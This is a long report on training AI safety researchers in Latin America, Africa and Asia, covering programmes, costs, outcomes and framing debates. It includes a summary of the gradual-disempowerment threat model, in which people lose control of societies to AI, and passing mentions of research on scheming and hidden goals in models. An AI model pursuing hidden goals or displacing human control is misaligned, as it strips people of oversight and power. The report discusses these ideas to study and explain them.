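Condor Camp, which began in Brazil in 2022, centered on a residential camp for talented university students. Participants heard lectures on alignment and governance, attended career workshops, gave short talks to one another and did exercises with visiting speakers. FGV, a leading Brazilian university, sent seven students to one edition, and two participants from earlier years returned to help run it.

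Condor Camp held three camps for Brazilians and a technical course for students from across Latin America. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2023) records a grant of $301,197, and its *Condor Camp* (2024) records another of $652,465.

Two former participants wrote a handbook on interpretability. They then started a class on the subject within FGV's undergraduate AI degree in Rio de Janeiro, according to Condor Camp's *AI Safety Camp South Africa*. A class like that can reach new students every year without anyone having to pay for a camp.

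In November 2024 Condor Camp took the format to South Africa, where 24 students attended. The organisers reported spending $61,004, or about $2,540 per participant, although the items they list add up to roughly $66,400. They asked students before and after the camp what was keeping them out of AI safety. The number who named a lack of knowledge fell from 15 to 8, while the number who named funding rose from 5 to 10. The camp seems to have helped with students' lack of knowledge and made them more aware of funding as an obstacle.

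Participants in the camp in South Africa founded the first AI safety groups at the University of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch University. The following month, Condor Camp's *Condor Global Southeast Asia* invited people aged 18 to 25 to a three-day version of the camp in Singapore.

The AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City started at a later stage of training, with a research project. AmAristizabal and Fernandez (2023), in *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship*, described an eight-week programme at ITAM, a Mexican university, for January and February 2024. Each fellow would agree a project with a mentor, usually leading to a research report. Applicants could come from any country and didn't need experience in machine learning. Mentors would receive $1,000 and could work remotely, so the organisers did not depend on finding senior alignment researchers in Mexico.

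Both programmes have since closed.

### Three phases, and what followed

In 2023 a Condor Camp organiser said that field-building in poorer countries had gone through three phases in just over a year. The account drew on work in Brazil and conversations with dozens of people running projects elsewhere.

The growth phase lasted until November 2022. Funders were willing to pay for experiments, and bright generalists started projects without knowing much about AI safety. They often presented AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a threat to future generations, a case that was hard to make in countries already facing so many urgent problems. The organiser thought that much of the value came from finding talented people and learning what might work in new places.

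The crisis phase began when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, and other funders became slower and more cautious. Scandals over racism and sexual harassment involving prominent people in the movement did further damage. The organiser had heard of professors in Brazil, India and Mexico warning students that AI safety was like a doomsday cult and lacked rigour.

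By this account, projects in poorer countries suffered more because many were experimental and their organisers were less able to go without an income. Someone who helps pay the family's bills can't wait months for a grant decision. Some projects eventually got their money, but by then the people meant to run them had moved on.

AI risk drew wider attention from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. ChatGPT had already made the risks easier to imagine. Organisers could now discuss extreme scenarios without first explaining effective altruism, and Condor Camp shifted its focus from a range of global risks towards AI.

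The organiser worried most about poor quality in this phase. A government official who met an unprepared AI safety group could easily turn to one of the many other groups with views on AI. The advice to new organisers was to start by teaching a few colleagues, ask experienced people for criticism early, and build a record of good work before approaching policymakers.

The account doesn't include the number of projects that opened or closed in each phase, so its claim that poorer countries were hit harder is plausible but untested. Its explanation for the changes in tone is easier to support. *Unlocking Careers in AI Safety through Event Methodology* describes Brazil's first alignment hackathon, held in December 2023, which produced three notable submissions and whose goals still included spreading the philosophy of effective altruism. In June 2026, teams in São Paulo and Florianópolis submitted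 eight reports to a much larger hackathon, which its organisers presented simply as an AI safety event.

The third phase was unstable. Public attention to AI kept growing, but Condor Camp closed even after receiving nearly $1 million in grants and expanding to two more continents. Many of the programmes that have grown since 2024 are more modest. They tend to serve one city or teach part-time, and several work closely with a university. This looks like a fourth phase, in which organisers are trying to build programmes that last, though it is too early to know whether they have succeeded.

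### Why Latin America has no permanent laboratory

The 2026 survey of Latin America found no university laboratory with both permanent academic posts and enough computing power to work on interpretability, oversight or tests for dangerous capabilities. The region does have strong machine learning groups, and the Buenos Aires papers show that people there can do this research.

According to the survey, this is because the region lacks senior researchers, permanent institutions and stable funding. The oldest local effort began only in 2022, so few people have had time to become senior. National science councils fund AI research but have no identifiable budget for safety. Promising graduates therefore go abroad for the next step, which leaves nobody to supervise the next group of students. Placing graduates overseas does not solve this problem unless some of them return or mentor remotely.

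Hackathons also suit volunteers better than research programmes do. A team can get a result in a weekend with borrowed computing power, but a research programme needs someone to repeat the experiment, fix what went wrong and spend a year on the next question.

The finding depends on a fairly strict definition of a safety laboratory. The University of Buenos Aires now has an organisation called Frontier Artificial Intelligence Research (FAIR), which BAISH describes as working on alignment, existential risks and evaluations. AISAR is based in the university's Institute of Computer Science, so its scholars have an academic home for six months. Neither is a large group with permanent safety posts, but FAIR would largely fill the gap if it kept its researchers for several years.

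In Brazil, researchers at the Federal University of Goiás built MiJaBench, a set of hostile prompts in English and Portuguese. They found that how likely a model is to refuse a harmful request can change sharply depending on which minority group the request targets. This is safety research in the broad sense, and the university has its own AI centre. Such a group could probably start working on severe risks more easily than a volunteer organisation could set up a laboratory.

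### One weekend in seventeen cities

The most direct comparison of local groups comes from the Global South AI Safety Hackathon in June 2026. Apart Research, a non-profit that runs AI safety research events, organised it with local partners. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages on technical safety, security, responsible AI or governance. The hackathon had 17 physical hubs and received 216 submissions in total.

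*Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026) describes how Gelves, a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon, organised the hub in six weeks. Of the 179 people who applied, 33 came and 25 submitted a report, although the last day fell on a national election. The hub cost about $3,430, or $104 per attendee, not counting Gelves's unpaid time or the judging and prizes that Apart provided.

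The Mexican hubs cost even less because universities and a state government lent them space. AI Safety México, in *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico*, puts the cost at about $35 per person. Of the 106 people who registered, 65 attended, and they submitted 19 reports. None of the attendees had done AI safety research before. Many arrived expecting to build a product, but a three-hour rehearsal on the first day revealed this in time for mentors to explain what a research question was. The organisers ran the event mainly in Spanish, which they thought had removed a barrier.

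Colombian teams won all three prizes for Latin America, but Apart had reserved a fixed number of prizes for each region, so the prizes don't show how Colombia compared with India or South Africa. The scores are more useful for that comparison, and Gelves lists how many reports from each hub city scored in the top fifth of all submissions. The table below adds up those counts by region.

| Region | Hub cities | Reports | Reports in the top fifth |
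|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 7 | 45 | 14 (31%) |
| Africa | 5 | 32 | 6 (19%) |
| India | 2 | 35 | 4 (11%) |
| Vietnam | 3 | 17 | 6 (35%) |

The differences mean less than they appear to. If Indian reports were as good as the average submission, we would expect about seven in the top fifth, but chance alone would produce four or fewer about one time in seven. Mentoring also varied between hubs. Bogotá had expert mentors available all weekend, and Gelves believed no other hub did.

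The hackathon results suggest that organisers can find capable beginners in many places at very little cost. They are much weaker evidence of whether those beginners would make good researchers, since speed and a neat idea count for a lot in a report written over a weekend. A hackathon is mainly a way of finding students, and its value depends on whether anyone has time to teach them afterwards.

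### Nairobi and Cape Town

The ILINA Program has trained young African researchers since 2022. In 2024 it combined a 12-week seminar, held in Nairobi and online, with a three-month supervised project for recent graduates. The program asked fellows to work at least 20 hours a week during the project and paid them $3,500 (ILINA Program, 2024).

ILINA's subject matter has narrowed over time. Open Philanthropy described an early grant of $294,000 to ILINA's organiser, Cecil Abungu, as support for a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The 2024 programme still covered animal welfare and pandemics as well as AI. ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* (2025) called for governance projects aimed mainly at catastrophic or existential risk from AI. One suggested topic was how to make governments in the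 Global South more concerned about existential risks.

The 2026 fellowship has separate governance and technical tracks, and applicants for the technical track need to know Python. According to the programme's listing, *Junior Research Fellowship*, fellows receive $5,000, work remotely and meet occasionally. ILINA focuses more on law and policy than the Buenos Aires hub does. ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* includes the question of how African policymakers could regulate AI in line with safety goals. This kind of research doesn't require a laboratory, so it is a sensible speciality for a programme with little computing power.

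AI Safety South Africa, which began as AI Safety Cape Town, has moved from introductory teaching to full-time research. It ran two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each, supported students after the Condor Camp, and completed four small projects for Britain's AI Security Institute. It then set up a three-month residential fellowship in Cape Town with the University of Cape Town and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems and people can cooperate.

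More than 1,000 people applied to the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship. The organisers hoped for 12 to 15 fellows but had 10, who worked from January to April 2026. AI Safety South Africa's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* estimated the cost at about $20,500 per fellow, nearly half of it for stipends. The fellows' mentors came from institutions such as Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto. One fellow designed a test of whether AI agents know when to share private information. Two others built a tool to check whether agents can faithfully represent people's views in a group discussion.

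The fellows came from eight countries, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Six of those countries are outside Africa, so at most four of the ten fellows came from Africa. This fits the programme's aim of making Cape Town an international research centre, where visas are easier to get than in London or San Francisco. A competitive fellowship in Africa therefore does not necessarily provide many places for Africans. The local benefit may come more from contact with the visitors and from staff who now know how to run such a programme.

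The University of Cape Town could provide a more permanent base. It hosts the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the Global Center on AI Governance, funded by a multi-year grant from Canadian and British public bodies. The hub plans to offer an AI safety course at honours level, the year of study after a South African bachelor's degree, according to the university's *About the Hub*. It also intends to train at least 20 researchers from seven or more countries, according to *Impact & Outcomes*. The hub's remit is broad, and some of those researchers may never work on loss of control, but a regular degree course would depend less on a single donor.

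Newer groups are less developed. ASH Nigeria has a leadership team of six and hopes to become the first hub in an African network.

### India and Southeast Asia

India has far more AI researchers than Argentina or South Africa, but there is much less public information on what its AI safety training programmes have achieved. The organiser who described the three phases thought some Indian groups had made good use of the crisis by improving their skills and planning ahead, but gave no figures. Participants in Bengaluru and New Delhi produced 35 reports at the 2026 hackathon, more than a quarter of the total from all hub cities.

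The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a part-time course from Australia, meets on Saturdays for 14 weeks and teaches a curriculum from ARENA, a well-known technical bootcamp in London. *Zac Broeren's Quick takes* lists Bangalore, Delhi and Hyderabad among twelve possible locations for a later round, depending on the number and strength of applicants. A Saturday course could suit Indian software engineers, who could find out whether they like alignment research without giving up a salary or leaving their families.

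The India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 did more to connect institutions than to create places for trainees. On 20 February, five organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, including the research group Digital Futures Lab, a responsible AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, and ITS Rio, a Brazilian technology institute. The network's founders said its purpose was to build the field of AI safety within the Global South.

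Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five initial projects: testing AI in many languages, classifying gender-related harms, developing guidelines for governments buying AI, improving evaluation methods, and assessing how useful AI tools are to doctors. All five are safety research in the broad sense, but none is mainly about loss of control. The network could still help someone who has just finished a technical course, because learning to evaluate a model in Tamil or Yoruba is good practice for evaluating one for dangerous capabilities. Several similar networks were starting at the same time, and Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, asked them to coordinate instead of competing.

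Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) reports that Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town announced the African Compute Initiative at an African meeting during the same summit. The initiative will share advanced chips and cloud computing among African universities, which could let students continue experiments that would otherwise end with a course.

In Southeast Asia, groups differ in whom they teach. *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025) describes AI Safety Asia as focusing on policy research and training for civil servants. The hackathon had three hubs in Vietnam, and TARA offered places in Manila and Singapore in 2026. A Filipino engineer could therefore take a technical course with classmates in Manila without needing a visa.

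### Where universities and public money already exist

Organisers in rich countries can focus on persuading trained people to change fields, because universities and governments already provide many research posts. TARA, a course that takes 14 Saturdays, first ran in Melbourne and Sydney in March 2025 for professionals and students who couldn't take months away from work or study. TARA reported that 90% of participants completed it, a high rate for a course of that length.

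The first round cost A$899 per participant (a little under US$600), but the organisers volunteered or were paid from other grants. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* estimates that the format would still be 5 to 15 times cheaper than an in-person fellowship. By early 2026 the format had spread to six cities, including Tokyo, and *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* reported about 75 accepted participants.

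Singapore has become a meeting place for the region. The Singapore AI Safety Hub provides shared offices and events, and had members from several international safety organisations when it launched. STARA's *Singapore Technical Alignment Research Accelerator* describes an earlier local project that planned to teach 12 people full-time for four weeks in June 2025. The project sought students from Singapore's top universities and engineers who wanted to change career.

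The hub's own fellowship, which ended on 4 December 2026, was for people with more experience. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* asked for a record of strong technical work and named mentors from institutions including Oxford, Tsinghua and Fudan. According to HeySuccess' *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship*, fellows received S$5,000 a month, free housing and up to US$30,000 for computing. The maximum computing budget alone is more than the cost of a fellow in Cape Town. Singapore can also bring Chinese and Western researchers together in person, which is increasingly difficult in Beijing or San Francisco.

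People can also get practice testing models through the government's safety institute, Singapore AISI. Its report *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accompanies a report on a challenge in which participants from 14 countries tested AI applications in English and regional languages for leaks of private data. The institute has also run joint tests of AI agents with its South Korean counterpart. This work deals with present-day security, but it also creates public-sector demand for people who can test models.

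In Canada, the Mila institute in Montreal started a six-month AI policy fellowship in August 2025. It paired people from other disciplines with Mila's AI researchers, and safety and governance made up only one of its seven themes (Mila, 2025). The programme ended in 2026, and Mila's *AI Policy Fellowship Publications* collects the fellows' work. Mila still has its professors, students and computers, whereas Brazil lost one of its main ways into the field when Condor Camp closed. Canadian professors who want to move into safety can also apply for public money when the research programme at Canada's AI Safety Institute calls for grant proposals.

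Japanese organisers put more effort into reaching established researchers. In 2024 AI Safety Tokyo and the company Noeon Research held a conference to introduce Japanese scientists to technical safety research. After surveying attendees, the organisers judged that it had achieved this. Tokyo has working scientists who can attend such a conference, but in a country without them, a student course is probably a better start.

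France's best-known contribution is ML4Good, an intensive camp on machine learning for AI safety that has since spread to other countries. Condor Camp ran a version for Latin Americans, and eight members of the Buenos Aires hub have attended ML4Good camps. Groups with few technical teachers can use these camps for the hardest part of the training and concentrate on finding students and supporting them afterwards.

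### Where participants ended up

A few programmes have tried to find out what their participants did afterwards. Others report only how many people attended, what they produced or how much they enjoyed the programme.

| Programme | Who was counted | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Condor Camp, Brazil | Alumni, with a 70% response rate to follow-up surveys | 4% in AI safety positions, 23% involved in research, 25% in community building |
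| Condor Camp, South Africa | 24 participants | 8 applied for entry-level fellowships or similar positions, 2 reached the later stages |
| BAISH | Members since 2024 | At least 5 in full-time roles, 20 in outside fellowships or courses |
| AI Safety South Africa | People it had supported by 2025 | At least 10 major career decisions in favour of AI safety |
| TARA | 15 graduates from 2025 | 9 in a fellowship or AI safety role within a year |
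| ILINA Program | Selected alumni | Names some of the fellowships they joined, but gives no totals |
| Bogotá hackathon | 16 survey respondents | 14 trying to move into AI safety |
| Mexican hackathon hubs | 65 attendees | 19 reports, with one project selected for a further fellowship |
| Mila policy fellowship | Fellows | Publications |

TARA has the highest success rate, but the sample is only 15 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 80%. Graduates who succeeded may also have been easier to track. The course accepts people with strong coding skills, many of them already in technical jobs, so they started much closer to employment than a Brazilian undergraduate at a first camp.

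Most Condor Camp students had not finished their degrees, and the surveys came only 6 or 12 months after the camps, so the 4% is less disappointing than it looks. But Condor Camp defines a position generously, as one of its two examples is a fellow at SPAR, a part-time mentoring programme. Alumni who had lost interest were also probably less likely to reply, so the true share may be lower.

BAISH's own directors hold some of the five full-time roles it reports, and they may have been heading for the field anyway. The count also includes jobs outside research, such as one member's post as a product engineer at 80,000 Hours, a British charity that gives career advice. Helping to build the field is useful, but a programme that mainly produces organisers will need some of them to recruit researchers.

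Most of these figures count fellowships as successes, although a fellowship is usually temporary. An analysis of roughly 650 people at nine established programmes, including MATS, found that 11% went on to another fellowship. The same person can therefore count as a success in two or three programmes' results before finding a permanent job, or without ever finding one.

The hackathon surveys measure intentions more than outcomes. Participants had just spent a weekend on AI safety with people they liked, and Gelves advised readers to take the 14 out of 16 result "with a pinch of salt". A survey in June 2027 would be much more informative.

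It is even harder to know what a programme changed. At Condor Camp's third Brazilian camp, 82% of participants thought they would have been unlikely to achieve similar results without it. They could only guess, and having just spent a free week with interesting people may have led them to overestimate the camp's effect. The programme tried to choose students who were new to the field, which made it less likely to take credit for people who were already entering it.

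Organisers could better estimate how much difference a fellowship makes by tracking the applicants they rejected. The Cape Town fellowship accepted ten people, about 1% of those who applied, and some of the rest must have been nearly as strong. If the organisers looked up the 20 best rejected applicants a year later and found that most had entered the field by another route, the fellowship would have made less difference than its alumni's careers suggest. One such group would be too small for a firm conclusion, but several programmes could combine their results.

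*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes programmes sending one another spreadsheets on applicants and participants in a dozen different formats. Bryan Sukidi, who works at the field-building group Kairos, is creating a shared directory called Talent Commons to replace them, using data that people have agreed to share. The directory is meant for recruitment, but it could also show which applicants in Nairobi or Bogotá went into research without being accepted to a programme, which would be hard to work out from the current spreadsheets.

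## How the message is received

Field-builders lose some people long before they can offer these people a place on a course. A student may not read English comfortably, may find talk of distant generations irrelevant, or may have a professor who thinks the subject isn't respectable. Others understand the arguments but object to spreading them.

### What exists in other languages

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended about $1.77 million for translations of material on existential risk, effective altruism and related subjects. Its *Funding for effective altruism related translation projects*, last updated in April 2025, lists fifteen languages, including Norwegian but not Chinese, Indonesian, Bengali or Swahili. Five of the six organisations it lists are national effective altruism groups, so a good part of the money went to places where the movement already had members.

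Open Phil first paid people to translate part-time. It made around 40 such grants, worth about $950,000 in total, and stopped in November 2023, according to an update to Rose (2022), *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content*. It then sought people who would work full-time and moved away from translators who didn't intend to oversee others.

Translated material is patchy. An unofficial Spanish version of *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, appeared in 2023. 80,000 Hours' *Translations of our content* includes a Spanish guide to careers in technical AI safety research, but the Spanish chapters of its general career guide come from the 2017 edition, five years before ChatGPT was released.

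Nobody seems to have measured whether translation changes who joins the field. The argument for translating is that it affects which ideas people come across. *Translating EA online content*, an account of a German project, reports that a German web search for "longtermism" turned up no introduction from the effective altruism movement, only two newspaper articles that called the idea unrealistic and possibly dangerous. A Portuguese speaker on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that most of their friends could read Steven Pinker in English but had first heard of him because a translation came out.

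One argument against translating introductory material is that the research happens in English. Someone who needs a translated introduction will struggle with the papers, the forums and most mentors, and the Buenos Aires hub expects good English even for its first course. A second objection is that translation can be rushed, a concern raised in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, a 2018 essay by Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours. The essay is still listed first in a long-running debate in the forum's *Translation* index.

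Translation probably helps most at the first stage of recruitment and does little at later stages. An organiser could test this cheaply by advertising one course in English to a random half of a university's students and in the local language to the other half, then comparing who applied and who finished.

### Words that mean something else

"Alignment" is ambiguous even in English. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classified conference papers with a language model instead of a keyword search, partly because the word can also mean lining up two images. In Spanish, *alineación* is also a football team's line-up, and the countries that stayed out of the Cold War blocs were *no alineados*. India and Indonesia helped found the Non-Aligned Movement, and a reader in either country might reasonably ask whom the machine is supposed to be aligned with, a question the English term makes easy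 to skip.

"Existential risk" could mislead German readers, because *existenziell* often describes a threat to someone's livelihood, such as losing a business. Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Chinese *anquan* each cover both safety and security. These are guesses about where readers could go wrong, since nobody seems to have tested what they understand. The obvious precaution is to describe the event ("people lose control of AI systems and can't get it back") before introducing the label.

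### Future generations and present poverty

Many early organisers in poorer countries relied on appeals to future generations, which can prompt listeners to think of people who are alive and in need. A student in Recife who is asked to work for the people of the twenty-fourth century can name several more urgent problems nearby.

The Condor Camp organiser who described the three phases of field-building thought many community builders were themselves uneasy with this appeal, and that some projects stayed half-committed to AI safety as a result. The organiser's remedy was to start from problems people already cared about. COVID-19 had closed schools, filled hospitals and damaged the economy, so someone who cared about schooling already had a reason to care about rare disasters.

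Another approach was to present safety research as a way for a country to catch up with the leaders in AI. The organiser saw a risk that a government might try to catch up but ignore safety if it regarded safety as a luxury that rich countries demand of poorer ones. Brazilian presidents of both left and right have treated environmental protection this way. The organiser noted that even Britain's prime minister had used safety to argue for building AI faster.

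The case for reducing AI existential risk can be made without longtermism. If advanced AI could kill everyone within a few decades, most of the people who would die are already alive, and many of them are young Africans and Asians. This argument depends on when advanced AI arrives rather than on what we owe future people, so it won't persuade listeners who think such systems are a century away.

It also avoids a complaint from within the study of existential risk. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of vast amounts of future value, and that this definition rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions most people don't share. (Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human abilities.) An organiser can accept this criticism and still talk about extinction.

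Warnings about extinction tend to persuade poorly in rich countries too. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group. Messages about risks to jobs and children did best. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Their related opinion survey covered only the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland.

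Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to mobilise voters, however, while a recruiter needs to persuade only a few people. If one student in a hundred changes thesis topic after a talk, that is a good result for a research field, though it would be a failure for a political campaign. They themselves note that the people already in AI safety are unusual in having responded to warnings of mortal danger.

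### Warnings about a cult

All the reports that professors in Brazil, India and Mexico compared AI safety to a doomsday cult come from one Condor Camp organiser, who called the evidence anecdotal. The reports are second-hand and date from the months after FTX collapsed. The organiser thought the professors' warnings had put some students off, but didn't say how many professors gave them or how many students listened.

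American critics were saying similar things. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates catastrophic risks, quotes a 2023 Washington Post article in which critics said the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". The complaint wasn't limited to poorer countries, though it may have done more damage there. Someone in Oxford who read about FTX might also have known a sober alignment researcher, while in a city with no such researchers, most people knew the field only from the headlines. The organiser added that a famous university on a speaker's CV didn't help if the first search result for the speaker's name was a scandal.

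By the middle of 2023 the organiser thought this problem had become much smaller. Warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, had put existential risk on the national news in Brazil. AI safety work is still linked to effective altruism through its funding. The Brazilian researcher who surveyed Latin America in 2026 found that American donors associated with the movement paid for nearly every safety programme there, and thought it reasonable that local institutions were wary of appearing to serve someone else's agenda. Chinese engineers' dislike of altruistic appeals, by contrast, had little to do with scandal.

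A professor who advised caution in early 2023 may have been fair, because the student would have been committing to a field with few supervisors, few papers at good conferences and a disgraced donor. The shortage of papers, at least, has ended, and showing those papers to a sceptical supervisor would probably work better than any argument about extinction.

### The objection that extinction talk displaces present harms

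Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, object to the message itself, so a better reputation would not satisfy them. According to TIME, Gebru runs the research institute DAIR, which also studies the poorly paid workers behind AI products, many of them in the Global South.

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements inspired both the attempt to build artificial general intelligence and the warnings about it. Believers expect the technology to bring either utopia or apocalypse, and fear of the apocalypse makes them keener to build it first. Gebru and Torres trace the underlying idea of intelligence to eugenics, which ranked people by their supposed worth. Their paper, which DAIR introduces in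 *The TESCREAL Bundle*, contends that companies use the language of "safety" to escape accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups.

The claim that extinction risk draws attention away from present harms does not depend on this history. Money, newspaper space and politicians' time are limited, and if extinction is treated as a real possibility, it outweighs any smaller harm almost by definition. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that once we are extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". On that reasoning, a lending system that wrongly refuses loans to women in Nairobi will never be the top priority. A hypothetical disaster is also convenient for companies because it has no victims yet who could sue them.

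Writers concerned with the Global South have made the point more strongly. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) accuses wealthy parties of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and cites the misinformation campaigns that Kenya endured before chatbots as an example of harm that had already happened. But it says existential risks should not be played down entirely.

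In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan questions whether the acronym explains anything. The history of these ideas matters less than either side tends to assume. A Kenyan student can find Stuart Russell's argument convincing without having heard of cosmism, and whether the argument is sound doesn't depend on who thought of it first. But even if the acronym is useless, talk of extinction could still be drawing attention away from the loans in Nairobi.

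*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or read none. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants remained more concerned about these immediate harms than about existential risks throughout. In one experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the next, larger experiment found no such drop.

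That is decent evidence about how much people worry after reading a few headlines. It provides little evidence about ministries and foundations, which have budgets to divide, and none about countries where fewer people have heard of either kind of risk.

Publication counts give a second, rougher test. Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 a year and overtook papers on AI ethics. Ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213 a year, and kept up with the growth of the conferences. At the machine learning and language conferences, however, ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers by 2025. Ethics research clearly didn't collapse, though it might have grown faster without competition from safety research.

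It is less clear where the money would otherwise have gone. Effective altruist donors also fund malaria prevention, so their grants to AI safety may take money from mosquito nets more often than from research on bias. That would be a different objection, and perhaps a more serious one for many African countries.

### Whose safety

Silva and Oduro were mainly concerned with whose harms count as a safety problem. Of the 2,182 safety papers they identified, 8 mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Among ethics papers, 1.8% named these communities, and at that rate about 40 of the safety papers would have done so.

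Some of this follows from the study's method, which covered only titles and abstracts and used a narrow definition of safety, close to the one in AI companies' own risk policies. The study also generally put papers on social bias in the ethics category. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this, so they also looked at how papers described racial harm, regardless of category. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described the harm in safety terms. Several of the others reported that filters for toxic language, which most people would consider a safety measure, worked badly for speakers of African American English, but still presented this as an ethics problem.

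The count of zero is less damning than it sounds, because a paper on the mathematics of interpretability has no reason to name any community. It is more telling that 11% of safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. A student in Salvador or Lagos who skims safety papers to see whether the field is about people like them will find very little.

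In the same data, only 28 of the safety papers were on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, which casts doubt on the idea that doomsday research has taken over the conferences.

In February 2025 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a series of commentaries intended to widen the definition of AI safety. The six contributors wrote about Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Okolo, who introduced the series, complained that safety discussions had concentrated on "speculative existential risks" at the expense of present harms, and that standard tests of AI models assume American law, history and culture. Okolo proposed building tests from exams such as the West African school certificate and Brazil's university entrance exam.

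The contributors wanted different things. Ben Kereopa-Yorke approached safety in Oceania through Indigenous ideas of environmental justice and control over data. Craig Ramlal wanted Caribbean countries to produce AI, not just supply data for it. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon asked for more trained people and for tests in Southeast Asian languages. Grace Chege wrote on openly available AI in Africa. She was also a junior scholar at ILINA, the Nairobi programme that now trains people to work on catastrophic risk, so the two camps already share some members.

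### Do severe risks concern every country?

Cecil Abungu, who runs ILINA, has answered the objection most directly. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) start from the possibility of misaligned AI doing serious damage worldwide, and ask what countries that don't build such systems can do about it. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) state their conclusion in their title, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. A pandemic engineered with AI would spread beyond the countries that trained the model, and it would do most harm where hospitals are weakest.

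This shows that poorer countries have a stake, but not that a Kenyan researcher should spend a career on the problem, since one country's researchers may have little influence over a laboratory in San Francisco. Encode Justice (2025), a youth organisation, gives some reasons to think they would have more: companies could exploit any country left out of international rules, and agreements made without most of the world would lack legitimacy.

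A more modest reply is that the two agendas can share methods. Someone who learns to probe a model for hidden prejudice can use much the same skills to probe it for hidden goals, and both camps want to see inside systems that companies keep closed. This doesn't settle the argument about money, because a researcher can't spend the same year on both, but it makes it easier to switch later, which helps a 22-year-old who isn't sure which problem matters more.

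### Losing control slowly

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies through a long series of ordinary decisions, without any AI rebelling. This is the reply most likely to interest someone who cares about national independence.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and governments serve people tolerably well at present. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also rely on people. Workers earn around 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so a business that ignores human wants goes bankrupt. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them reasonably content.

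If AI did most work better and more cheaply than people, a company that kept its human staff would lose to one that didn't. Wages would fall, and so would people's power as consumers. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters. Companies that grew rich from AI could spend their money on changing laws and public opinion, which would speed up the replacement of workers, so trouble in one part of society would make the others worse.

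People might stay comfortable for a long time while their share of influence shrank. In the worst case, machines would outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford to live. This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked, so alignment in the usual sense would not be enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

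A country that rents its AI from abroad might lose control early. If a Kenyan insurer replaces its clerks with an American model, money that it used to pay as wages in Nairobi goes to California as fees, where Kenya can't easily tax it. A Brazilian researcher recognised the pattern from Latin American arguments about economic dependency, and thought that fears about sovereignty and loss of control were the same fear on different timescales.

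*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people steadily lose power. Mass unemployment might well interrupt it, through elections or riots, before people lost control permanently. Another difficulty is that the shared worry can lead to opposite remedies. Someone worried about sovereignty may want a national model, and Chile's AI centre coordinates a regional one, LatamGPT. But being local doesn't make a model safer, and the Brazilian researcher looked for systematic safety tests of LatamGPT and found none.

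### Safety in more than one language

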